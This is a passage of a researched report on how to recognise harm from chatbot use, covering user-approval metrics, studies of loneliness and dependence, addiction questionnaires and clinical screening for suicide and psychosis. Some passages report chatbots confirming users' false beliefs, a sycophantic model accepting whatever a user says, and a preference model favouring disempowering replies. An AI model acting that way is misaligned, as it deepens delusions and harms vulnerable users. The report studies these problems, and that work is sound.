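The pattern partly reversed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened. Users whose actions or value judgments seemed to have been distorted gave fewer thumbs-up than average. This nearly follows from the definition, because regret was one of the signs. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. They may be grateful to the chatbot, for example if they think it has exposed a conspiracy against them.

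A company that treated approval as a sign of safety would be reassured by some of the conversations it most needed to examine. A thumbs-up records how the user felt before acting on the advice, or while still believing it. The users who click are also unusual, since most of them have just had a particularly good or bad conversation. However, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were a small minority of those that users rated, so a thumbs-up is not itself a warning sign.

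Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Developers use such models to score replies during training. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the model pick the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI judges reviewing millions of conversations found some faults that users did not seem to notice, which suggests that judges given explicit instructions about what to look for can find faults that approval does not reveal.

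In the same sample, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, users may have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

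OpenAI found heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in about 0.08% of conversations. Because the first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations, they don't show whether attachment is more common on ChatGPT.

The same share of users showing attachment can produce conversation rates that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose 10,000 people each have ten conversations a week, and 15 of them (0.15%) show attachment. If each of the 15 shows it in one conversation, it appears in 0.015% of the 100,000 conversations. If they show it in every conversation, it appears in 0.15%. Phang and colleagues used a third measure, the share of each person's conversations that contain a cue, and applied it mainly to heavy voice users.

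The reported rate depends on the severity threshold as much as on the unit. Anthropic's rate for attachment is 0.08% for severe cases alone, about 0.3% with moderate cases included, and nearly 1% with mild ones as well. OpenAI has a single category, and outsiders can't tell where it would begin on Anthropic's scale. OpenAI's definition also combines exclusive attachment with damage to the rest of the user's life, whereas Anthropic rates attachment and dependency separately.

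The two companies' measures differ even more for delusions. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania regardless of how ChatGPT replies, while Anthropic's reality distortion category depends on Claude's reply. If a user described hearing voices and the chatbot responded perfectly, OpenAI would still count the user, but Anthropic would classify the same conversation as having no potential for reality distortion.

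A fair comparison would apply one set of definitions to both companies' conversations. Phang et al. and Sharma et al. have both published their classifier prompts, so outside researchers could at least run both sets on the same donated chats and measure how often the results match.

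## Trials and follow-up studies of which signs go with worse outcomes

Company data show how often a marker occurs, but not whether the people who display it are worse off. To find out, researchers have to measure well-being separately, usually with a questionnaire, and see which kinds of chatbot use go with lower scores.

### Time spent with the chatbot

Alongside their study of heavy voice users, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days (Phang et al.). The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person per day.

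The assigned conditions seem to have made little difference. In March 2025, the researchers first reported that voice chatbots initially appeared better than text at easing loneliness, though the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. In the revised paper, they found no significant effect of either the mode or the kind of conversation. Participants were on average less lonely at the end of the month, but they all used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether they would have become less lonely without one.

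The trial's better-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day had "higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use, and lower socialization", as quoted in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation. Someone having a bad month might talk to ChatGPT for longer and also end the month lonelier. To test whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to long daily sessions and others to short ones.

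### Companionship, disclosure and offline support

Among Character.AI users, heavier use went with higher well-being. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. The well-being score averaged answers to six questions about life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

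The researchers measured companionship in three ways, because people's stated reasons for using the app often differed from how they used it.

| Measure of companionship | How common it was | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose it as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
| The user described their favourite chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
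| Share of the user's donated sessions that software classed as companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one such session | −0.27 |

The last column shows the difference in well-being after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status, length of time on the app and intensity of use. The −0.48 is about the same as the gap between single users and those in a relationship (−0.47). The size of the third figure can't be compared with the others because it comes from a proportion instead of a yes-or-no answer. But it points in the same direction, which matters because a user who feels low on the day of the survey may describe everything more gloomily, but that mood can't change what they wrote to a chatbot months earlier.

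Zhang and colleagues also examined whether the link was stronger for some users than for others. Their intensity score combined time per day and number of chatbots with questions about emotional connection and daily routine. In the analysis based on users' main reason, one standard deviation more intensity changed well-being by

0.30 − 0.31 × C

where C is 1 for people who mainly wanted companionship and 0 for everyone else. So well-being rose by 0.30 with intensity among other users, and hardly changed (−0.01) among companionship users. The researchers describe this as a stronger negative link at high intensity, which is correct, since the gap between the two groups widens. But intensive companionship users were no worse off than light ones. They only lacked the higher well-being that went with intensive use in everybody else.

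Disclosure looks more worrying. The same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38 × C, so among companionship users, well-being was 0.30 lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose to the chatbot. Among other users, it was slightly higher. But this pattern was clear only when the researchers identified companionship users by their main reason for chatting. It was weaker and not statistically significant when they used the relationship descriptions instead, and they could not get the analysis to work with the chat logs.

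Of the logged conversations with the most personal disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. The pattern may arise because people with more problems have more to disclose, and they would have low well-being whether or not they told a chatbot.

Offline support had the strongest link to well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured it by asking people how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Well-being was 0.49 higher for each additional standard deviation of this support. In the same analysis, it was 0.22 lower among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. People with fewer confidants were somewhat more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, and more willing to disclose to it. The researchers found no evidence that this companionship made up for having fewer confidants, though their estimate doesn't rule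 out a small benefit.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so the results can't show whether chatbot use or low well-being came first. The well-being score makes this harder to tell because half of its questions concern loneliness, support and belonging. A person who turns to a chatbot because they have few friends will score low on those questions even if the chatbot has had no effect on them.

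### Using a chatbot to manage feelings

The five-week experiment mentioned earlier, led by Mohit Chandra in 2024 and described by Suh and colleagues, assigned 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as personal struggles and stress. Another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot and saw it as more empathetic, but neither group reported becoming more dependent. Five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, and people who talk about their feelings because a study requires it may differ from those who do so because they have nobody else to talk to.

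A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again. The two groups no longer differed reliably on any outcome tested, including dependence and problematic use, so the researchers combined them and looked for early signs of problematic use. People who were more motivated to use AI after the experiment tended to have higher problematic-use scores a year later. Each additional standard deviation of overall motivation went with a score 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale. The figure was 0.33 for social motives, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical purposes, but the sample was too small to tell whether the motives differed in their effect sizes.

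The researchers then examined what connected motivation to later problems. They estimated how strongly motivation predicted a particular kind of use and how strongly that use was associated with problematic use, then multiplied the two estimates.

| Path from overall motivation to problematic use | Calculation | Share of the total link |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties | 0.58 × 0.55 = 0.32 | 60% |
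| Using AI often | 0.33 × 0.29 = 0.10 | 18% |
| Using AI for tasks and learning | 0.37 × 0.19 = 0.07 | 13% |

When Suh and colleagues analysed all the paths together, emotional use still had the largest role, frequency of use had a small one, and using AI for tasks no longer mattered. Emotional use also accounted for nearly all of the link between practical motives and later problems. This fits the accounts of people such as Adam Raine, who began by using AI for homework. But the study asked about the purpose of use only at the end, so it could not show anyone moving from practical to emotional use.

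Asking only at the end also weakens the main result. Emotional use and problematic use were measured in the same survey, so some people might have lost control of their chatbot use first and started bringing it their feelings afterwards. The two measures also overlap, because the problematic-use scale includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings. This overlap in the questions is probably part of why emotional purpose was more strongly linked to problematic use than frequency was.

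Few participants had a serious problem. Only seven scored above the middle of the problematic-use scale, and nobody's average answer reached "somewhat agree". Of the 35 people who did not return, 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. The results therefore mostly describe differences between people with no problem and people with a slight one. The pattern might be different for someone who uses a chatbot compulsively every night.

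### How attachments form, and what happens when the chatbot changes

Hwang and colleagues studied how quickly people get used to a new chatbot. After surveying companion-app users, they had 110 of the respondents talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. At first, participants saw it quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they came to see Study Bot.

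A person's way of relating to chatbots seems to carry over from one to the next, even when the new one has no designed personality. Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend within three conversations may have formed that habit elsewhere, and a company that looks only at its own logs would not know. Everyone in the study already used a companion app, so it shows less about how a first attachment begins.

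*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect of chatbot use on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. But participants with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. This impact was self-reported and could be good or bad. An average effect near zero could still hide changes in a minority of users.

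Attachment to a chatbot is easiest to see when something interrupts the relationship. Researchers at Harvard Business School studied Replika users after the company removed erotic roleplay from the app in February 2023. Many users felt that their companion's identity was gone, and those who did tended to mourn the old companion and value the new one less. In related surveys, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

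This research is good evidence that the attachment was real, but weaker evidence that it had been harming anyone. People grieve for good relationships as well as bad ones, and here the company caused the distress by changing the product. Mourning after an update is relational harm under the definition used earlier, but it is little evidence of how the user was doing before the update. Companies also see this sign only after they have made the change. The research may be most useful as a warning to companies that sudden changes can hurt users who had seemed content.

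### Whether loneliness comes first

Lonely people may seek out chatbots and also report low well-being for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If so, companionship use would go with low well-being in a survey even if it had no effect. Researchers could test this by following the same people for longer and checking whether companionship use or well-being changes first.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. An increase in social chatbot use predicted later increases in emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk told 404 Media that the isolation effects were small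 and similar in size in both directions. He warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in a person's life could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

In Suh and colleagues' data, loneliness at the start of the 2024 experiment had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), while loneliness at the follow-up had a moderate one (0.29). The people in that group who later had trouble controlling their use had not been unusually lonely beforehand, which gives less support to the explanation that loneliness came first. With 114 people, though, the study could have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.2.

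Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect, because random assignment puts about the same number of lonely people in each group. Some show a benefit. Knowledge at Wharton describes studies in which a 15-minute conversation with a warm, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. People who had such conversations every day for a week also reported less loneliness.

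The benefit seems to fade over longer periods. In an experiment at the University of British Columbia, 300 first-term students each spent two weeks either texting another new student, talking to a friendly chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the group who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot improved students' mood compared with journaling.

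In a much larger French experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) reports that the study included 12,365 people and that participants found the conversations enjoyable.

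This is strong evidence against the idea that loneliness explains everything, because the researchers chose who would have the conversations. But a sample that large can detect very small effects, so a clear result may reflect only a small change in people's lives. Many participants would never have confided in a chatbot unless asked. People who seek out a companion might benefit or be hurt more than these participants.

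In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being did not change.

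These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces these small exchanges, which help people stay in touch. If they are right, some of the loneliness comes from conversations with no relational markers in the log, such as when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of calling their mother.

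Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. The dropout rate was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%). Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing data, but no adjustment can fully replace it.

The experiments suggest that chatbot use can make people somewhat lonelier, and the year-long study suggests that loneliness also leads people to chatbots. Prior loneliness probably explains much of the low well-being among companionship users, especially as Zhang and colleagues included loneliness in their well-being score. But it can't explain why people became lonelier when researchers told them to have personal conversations with AI.

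### Comparing the predictors

Spending more time with a chatbot, using it for emotional purposes, disclosing personal information to it and lacking offline support each go with worse outcomes in at least one of these studies. The evidence is more consistent for some of these signs than for others, and the possible alternative explanations also differ.

| Possible predictor | Evidence that it matters | Main reason for doubt |
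|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Heavy use went with worse outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial | Intensive use went with higher well-being on Character.AI |
| Emotional purpose | Suh and colleagues found it explained more than frequency did | They measured it at the same time as the outcome, with similar questions |
| Disclosure | It went with lower well-being among people who mainly wanted companionship | The link was clear with only one measure of companionship, and distress gives people more to disclose |
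| Few people to confide in | It had the strongest link with low well-being in Zhang and colleagues' survey | It lowers well-being in people who never use chatbots too |

Time spent is the easiest of these signs for a company to measure and probably the least useful alone. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used AI for longer each day benefited no more from giving it up than lighter users did. But people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer became less lonely during the break, perhaps because they had built more of their routine around it. A year of moderate use may therefore deserve more attention than a week of long sessions.

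Using a chatbot for emotional reasons is the best candidate for an early sign of problematic use, since frequency of use explained much less and the French experiment suggests that personal conversations can do some harm. Most people who use a chatbot for comfort won't develop a problem, so this sign is a reason to watch for later ones, such as whether the person can stop.

Disclosure and offline support are probably more useful as signs when considered together, since confiding in a chatbot is more worrying when the user has nobody else to tell. Nobody has yet tested whether that combination predicts harm. Researchers would need to measure all four predictors in the same people before any problem appears, then follow them long enough to see who gets worse.

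## Questionnaires and clinical screening

If someone tries to give up a chatbot, fails and tells nobody, the chat log may show little sign of it, but a clinician can ask about it. Most of the questions psychologists have devised for this purpose come from research on gambling, gaming and social media, and are based on the idea that people can become addicted to an activity much as they can to a drug.

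### The six components of behavioral addiction

The psychologist Mark Griffiths identified six components of behavioral addiction. The chatbot examples below are invented.

| Component | Chatbot example | What the chatbot's records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts | A student plans the next scene of a roleplay during lectures | Little, unless the student mentions it |
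| Mood change: the person uses it to alter how they feel | A man opens the app after every argument to calm down | Often clear from the messages |
| Tolerance: the person needs more for the same effect | Twenty minutes used to be enough, and now it takes two hours | Longer use, but not the reason for it |
| Withdrawal: the person feels bad without it | A woman is irritable all weekend because her phone is broken | Only a gap in use |
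| Conflict: it interferes with the rest of life | A couple argue because he chats through dinner | Little, unless he mentions it |
| Relapse: attempts to cut down fail | A teenager deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday | The reinstallation, but not the intention to stop |

Mood change is the easiest component to see in messages, but it's also the least specific, since people also turn to friends, music and food to change their mood. Withdrawal and conflict mostly happen away from the app. It therefore works better to ask a person about the components than to search for them in a transcript.

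The closest precedent for a diagnosis of problematic chatbot use is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises. People with the disorder lose control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite the consequences, typically for a year. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) points out that neither the WHO's manual nor the American Psychiatric Association's lists an equivalent for chatbots.

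### What Reddit users described

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the six components in users' own writing. The team, based mainly at the University of British Columbia, searched 14 Reddit communities for discussions of chatbots and addiction. They kept 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use, and 197 of these mentioned at least one symptom.

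Among those 197, salience was the most common component (55%), followed by conflict (32%), relapse (23%), withdrawal (19%) and mood change (14%). Mood change may be low only because people asking for help with an addiction write about what troubles them, and so don't mention feeling better after a chat.

The researchers did not find tolerance in its usual form. Some people spent more time with chatbots, but more often people broadened their use by opening more threads or seeking new kinds of support. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be how tolerance appears with chatbots. They may be right, but people also find more uses for any tool as they get to know it.

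They found three patterns of use:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 entries).** The user becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and may prefer them to ordinary life.
- **Pseudosocial companionship (86 entries).** The user treats the chatbot as a close friend or partner and neglects people or responsibilities.
- **Epistemic rabbit holes (13 entries).** The user compulsively asks one question after another, sometimes believing that this is productive.

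The other 110 entries did not fit clearly into one type.

The research on donated conversations may miss many people in the largest group, roleplay, because Nguyen and colleagues excluded transcripts that consisted only of roleplay. A person who writes only fiction can still be unable to stop. The third group would also be hard to detect, because their messages might contain no affection or personal disclosure.

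The type may also affect what helps. Hobbies and substitutes such as writing stories without a chatbot helped in 18 of the 19 entries that mentioned them, mostly from roleplayers. Making real connections helped all four companionship users who reported trying it and none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a clinician should ask what a person uses the chatbot for before recommending more social contact.

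The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for people who already described themselves as addicted. The three people who classified the posts had backgrounds in computing or biology, not clinical work, and could not question the writers. Their agreement was good (kappa 0.78), but that doesn't show that a psychiatrist would have diagnosed the same people.

### The main questionnaires

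Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires on problematic chatbot use, each backed by only a few studies. Some were adapted from older questionnaires. The six-question PUCAI-6, for example, began as a questionnaire about Facebook. Researchers replaced "Facebook" with "social media" and later replaced that with "conversational AI", according to *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*.

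*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire of the same name, designed to measure reliance on a chatbot for tasks separately from attachment to it as a companion. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two parts in Spain, and *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* reports them among German speakers. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a Spanish version of another questionnaire, the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale.

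| Scale | Questions and scoring | What it measures | Who has taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 questions scored 1–4 (total 11–44) | Preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict and mood change | 1,040 adults in Taiwan; 391 adults for the Turkish version |
| PUCAI-6 | 6 questions scored 1–5 (total 6–30) | The same six areas, with one question each | College students |
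| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 questions scored 1–7 (total 8–56) | Use for information and tasks, intensity of use, and discomfort without it | University students, for the Spanish version |
| LLM-D12 | 12 questions scored 1–6 (total 12–72) | Reliance for tasks and decisions (6 questions); treating the chatbot as a companion (6 questions) | 526 people in the UK; 386 in Spain; 402 German speakers |

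A higher score on any of the four scales means more problematic or dependent use, but none has an agreed cutoff for diagnosing a problem. Nobody has established, for example, how serious a score of 30 out of 44 on the first scale is. This makes estimates of prevalence hard to interpret. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns in a third of undergraduates. Among the adults whom Suh and colleagues followed for a year, the average score on an adapted version of the ChatGPT scale was 1.62 out of 5. These groups differ in age, country and the questions they answered.

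Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, surveyed 19,484 Chinese schoolchildren. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a five-question scale on 5,855 people to measure emotional dependence separately from time spent. Even with large samples, studies of this kind mainly check whether people answer related questions consistently. Researchers would have to compare the scores with clinical interviews to learn whether a high score identifies someone who needs help, and Vasiliu finds that the evidence so far lacks such clinical support.

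A consistent scale can also measure the wrong thing. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found that many scales did not match the problem they were meant to measure. One scale combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which suggests a loss of control, and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which may describe a happy user, in a single score. Another study took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

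LLM-D12 avoids this by scoring tasks and companionship separately, but a high companionship score is better evidence of closeness than of harm. The companionship questions cover whether people share details of their private lives with the chatbot and interact with it like a genuine companion. These closely match the two behaviors that Nguyen and colleagues found most often in donated conversations, usually without visible harm. Yankouskaya and colleagues themselves say that dependency on a chatbot does not necessarily indicate dysfunction.

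### How much of a questionnaire a conversation could answer

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) lists the 11 questions on problematic use from the 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. A company could use its own records to answer one of them, whether the person spends progressively more time on the chatbot. The person's messages would often show the answer to another, whether they turn to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

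Records offer only hints about three more. Messages at 4 a.m. might mean lost sleep or a night shift, many short visits might mean that someone opens the app without intending to, and a deleted and restored account might mean a failed attempt to stop. The other six depend on what the user discloses: lingering thoughts about the chatbot, irritability without it, lost interest in other activities, postponed tasks, heavy use despite problems, and lying to family, friends or therapists about the amount of use. The last is particularly hard to observe because someone hiding their chatbot use from a therapist has no need to mention this to the chatbot, even though they have no need to conceal it there.

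### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Vasiliu's main objection is that these scales may be circular. If researchers adapt the items from the symptoms of gaming addiction, people who agree with those items will appear to have something like gaming addiction. Dagnino and colleagues likewise argue that most scales presuppose the structure of an addiction instead of testing for it.

A second objection concerns the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on Onour Impram and Attila Szabo's review of 12 studies. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies had not demonstrated true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, is upset by separation, and feels secure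 enough because of them to explore the world. Chat logs contain plenty of comfort-seeking and some fear of separation, but they seldom show whether a chatbot gives somebody the confidence to go out and do other things.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 290 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but their overall scores on the dependence scales were on the "disagree" side, as were everyone else's. When asked what dependence meant, participants described using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional work. Many also worried that their own abilities were fading.

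The scales still have some use, since people who felt more dependent tended to agree more with several of the questions, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Most of these users meant something other than a relationship by dependence, since only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may reasonably call herself dependent while disagreeing that losing it would be unbearable. The task half of LLM-D12 comes closer to measuring this kind of dependence.

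Milton and colleagues also found that the dependent group used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and that the dependent group's use had increased more over time. Typical session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups. The researchers contrast this with companion chatbot laws that focus on long sessions.

Shen and colleagues answer critics who see too little evidence of real harm by pointing to Reddit users who describe harms such as neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit. Dongwook Yoon, one of the researchers, complains in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue". The posts are good evidence that some people lose control of their use and suffer for it, but weaker evidence of a new disorder. In 22 of the roleplay entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which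 means fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. Some had struggled with it long before they found a chatbot, so the chatbot may have worsened an existing problem.

Impram and Szabo reviewed only 12 studies, published or posted by 2025, and had lost the records of their original search. A lack of proof in so few studies does not show that chatbot addiction doesn't exist. For recognising harm, though, whether it is called an addiction matters less than whether the person has lost control of their chatbot use and is worse off as a result.

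### Screening for depression and suicidal thoughts

In the Chinese study Vasiliu cites, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A clinician whose patient relies heavily on a chatbot therefore has reason to check for both conditions.

The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, including low mood, lost interest, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 out of 27 is the usual cutoff for further assessment. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) pooled studies that compared the questionnaire with careful clinical interviews. At that cutoff, the PHQ-9 identified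 88% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it.

The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, catches a much larger share of people with depression than software has caught from chat histories. Sehgal and colleagues' language model identified only about half of the ChatGPT users with at least moderate symptoms, though their standard for who counts as depressed was different. A high PHQ-9 score still isn't a diagnosis. In a group where one person in ten has major depression, only about two in five of those who score above the cutoff would have it.

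The Columbia scale screens for suicidal thoughts and behavior. The first two questions in the short version are whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. Anyone who answers yes to the second also answers questions about a method, some intention to act, and a plan that they intend to carry out. Everyone answers a final question about attempts and preparations. An intention to act, or an attempt or preparations within the past three months, usually puts a person in the highest risk group.

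According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine's messages moved through several of these steps. A person using the scale could have recognized the risk from the attempts he had already described, without the last photograph, which OpenAI's moderation software missed.

Answers to the Columbia scale can help predict suicidal behavior. In *Prediction of Suicidal Behavior in Clinical Research*, Mundt, Greist and colleagues (2013) studied patients who answered the scale's questions through an automated system. Those who reported a past intention to act, past suicidal behavior or both were four to nine times as likely to report suicidal behavior later. The result also suggests that people will at least sometimes answer such questions truthfully when no human is asking.

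Predicting a suicide is far harder. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that only about 41% of people who died by suicide had reported suicidal thoughts when asked earlier. Some must have hidden them, and others probably developed them later. In 2022, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised clinicians not to use screening tools to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment. If someone reports suicidal thoughts, that is a reason to talk further and make a safety plan, but other worrying signs still warrant follow-up when the person denies having such thoughts.

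Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about suicide. Some people avoid asking for fear of prompting such thoughts.

### Screening for early psychosis

Screening for psychosis usually has two stages. In the Prodromal Questionnaire–Brief, people answer 21 yes-or-no questions about unusual experiences, such as hearing things that others don't, and say how distressing each one is. Those with high scores then have a longer interview. *Psychosis risk screening with the Prodromal Questionnaire* (Loewy, Pearson and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of the questionnaire on 141 young people at specialist clinics, where staff could follow up positive results. When distress was taken into account, it identified 88% of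 those whom the interview found to be psychotic or at high risk, but also gave positive results for 32% of the rest.

The interview matters because it measures how strongly a person holds a belief. In one widely used version, the interviewer rates unusual beliefs from 0 to 6. Someone in the middle of the range may suspect that strangers are sending them signals but still doubt it, while someone rated 6 has no doubt, at least at times. A chatbot that keeps confirming the belief could remove that doubt, so the interviewer should ask both what the patient thinks and what the chatbot has said about the belief.

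Self-report becomes less reliable as conviction grows. A person who is certain they have invented a way to see the future may not consider it an unusual experience or find it distressing. Relatives can then be better witnesses, as they were for the user in Doe v. OpenAI.

### Warning signs in language and behavior

Clinicians have long treated hopelessness as a sign of suicide risk. McMillan, Gilbody and colleagues (2007) found in *Can we predict suicide and non-fatal self-harm with the Beck Hopelessness Scale?* that a high score on this standard questionnaire identified 80% of people who later died by suicide, but also flagged 58% of those who didn't. Hopelessness is too common among distressed people for a high score to single out the few who will die by suicide.

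Feeling like a burden on others is central to one influential theory of suicide, and lost sleep often accompanies depression, mania and psychosis. But *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) examined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that no single factor predicted suicide much better than chance.

Word choice gives some further information. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) found that absolute words such as "always", "nothing" and "completely" were more common in online forums about anxiety and depression than in comparison forums, and more common still in forums about suicidal thoughts. This is a difference between groups, so one person's use of such words is weak evidence about that person. A change from how they normally write would be more informative.

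| Sign | What a conversation could reveal | What someone would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | "Nothing is ever going to change" | Whether the feeling has lasted, and whether it includes thoughts of suicide |
| Feeling like a burden | "They'd be better off without me" | Whether the person means being dead or, for example, moving out |
| Lost sleep | Messages throughout the night, several nights running | Whether they slept during the day, and whether they feel tired or unusually energetic |
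| Growing conviction | A move from "could this be true?" to "I know it is" | What else could explain it, and what they plan to do about it |
| Withdrawal from people | Cancelled plans, or fewer mentions of friends | Whom they have seen this week, and whether they wanted to |
| Suicidal intent | An explicit statement, or a reference to preparations | Whether they have a plan, intend to act on it and have the means |

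A chatbot could ask most of the questions in the last column itself. But it would have trouble checking the answers, and a user who fears losing access to it might give reassuring ones. Conviction is especially hard to assess, because a sycophantic model might ask what else could explain a belief and then accept whatever the user says.

### What clinicians can ask about chatbot use

The Danish psychiatric notes described earlier mention chatbots only when a patient or clinician happened to raise the subject, so a routine question would be an obvious improvement. Vasiliu offers clinicians a provisional framework with four features, and stresses that it doesn't define a disorder. Each converts easily into a question:

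- **Loss of control:** "Have you tried to cut down, and what happened?"
- **Damage to daily life:** "Has it affected your work, your studies or the people close to you?"
- **Emotional reliance:** "When you're upset, do you go to the chatbot first? Who else do you talk to?"
- **Persistence despite harm:** "Have you carried on even though you could see it was causing problems?"

The third describes many people who are doing well, so it should count for little without one of the others. In UBC's article, Shen gives users a simpler test. If a chatbot starts replacing sleep, relationships or daily routines, Shen advises them to pause and check in with someone they trust.

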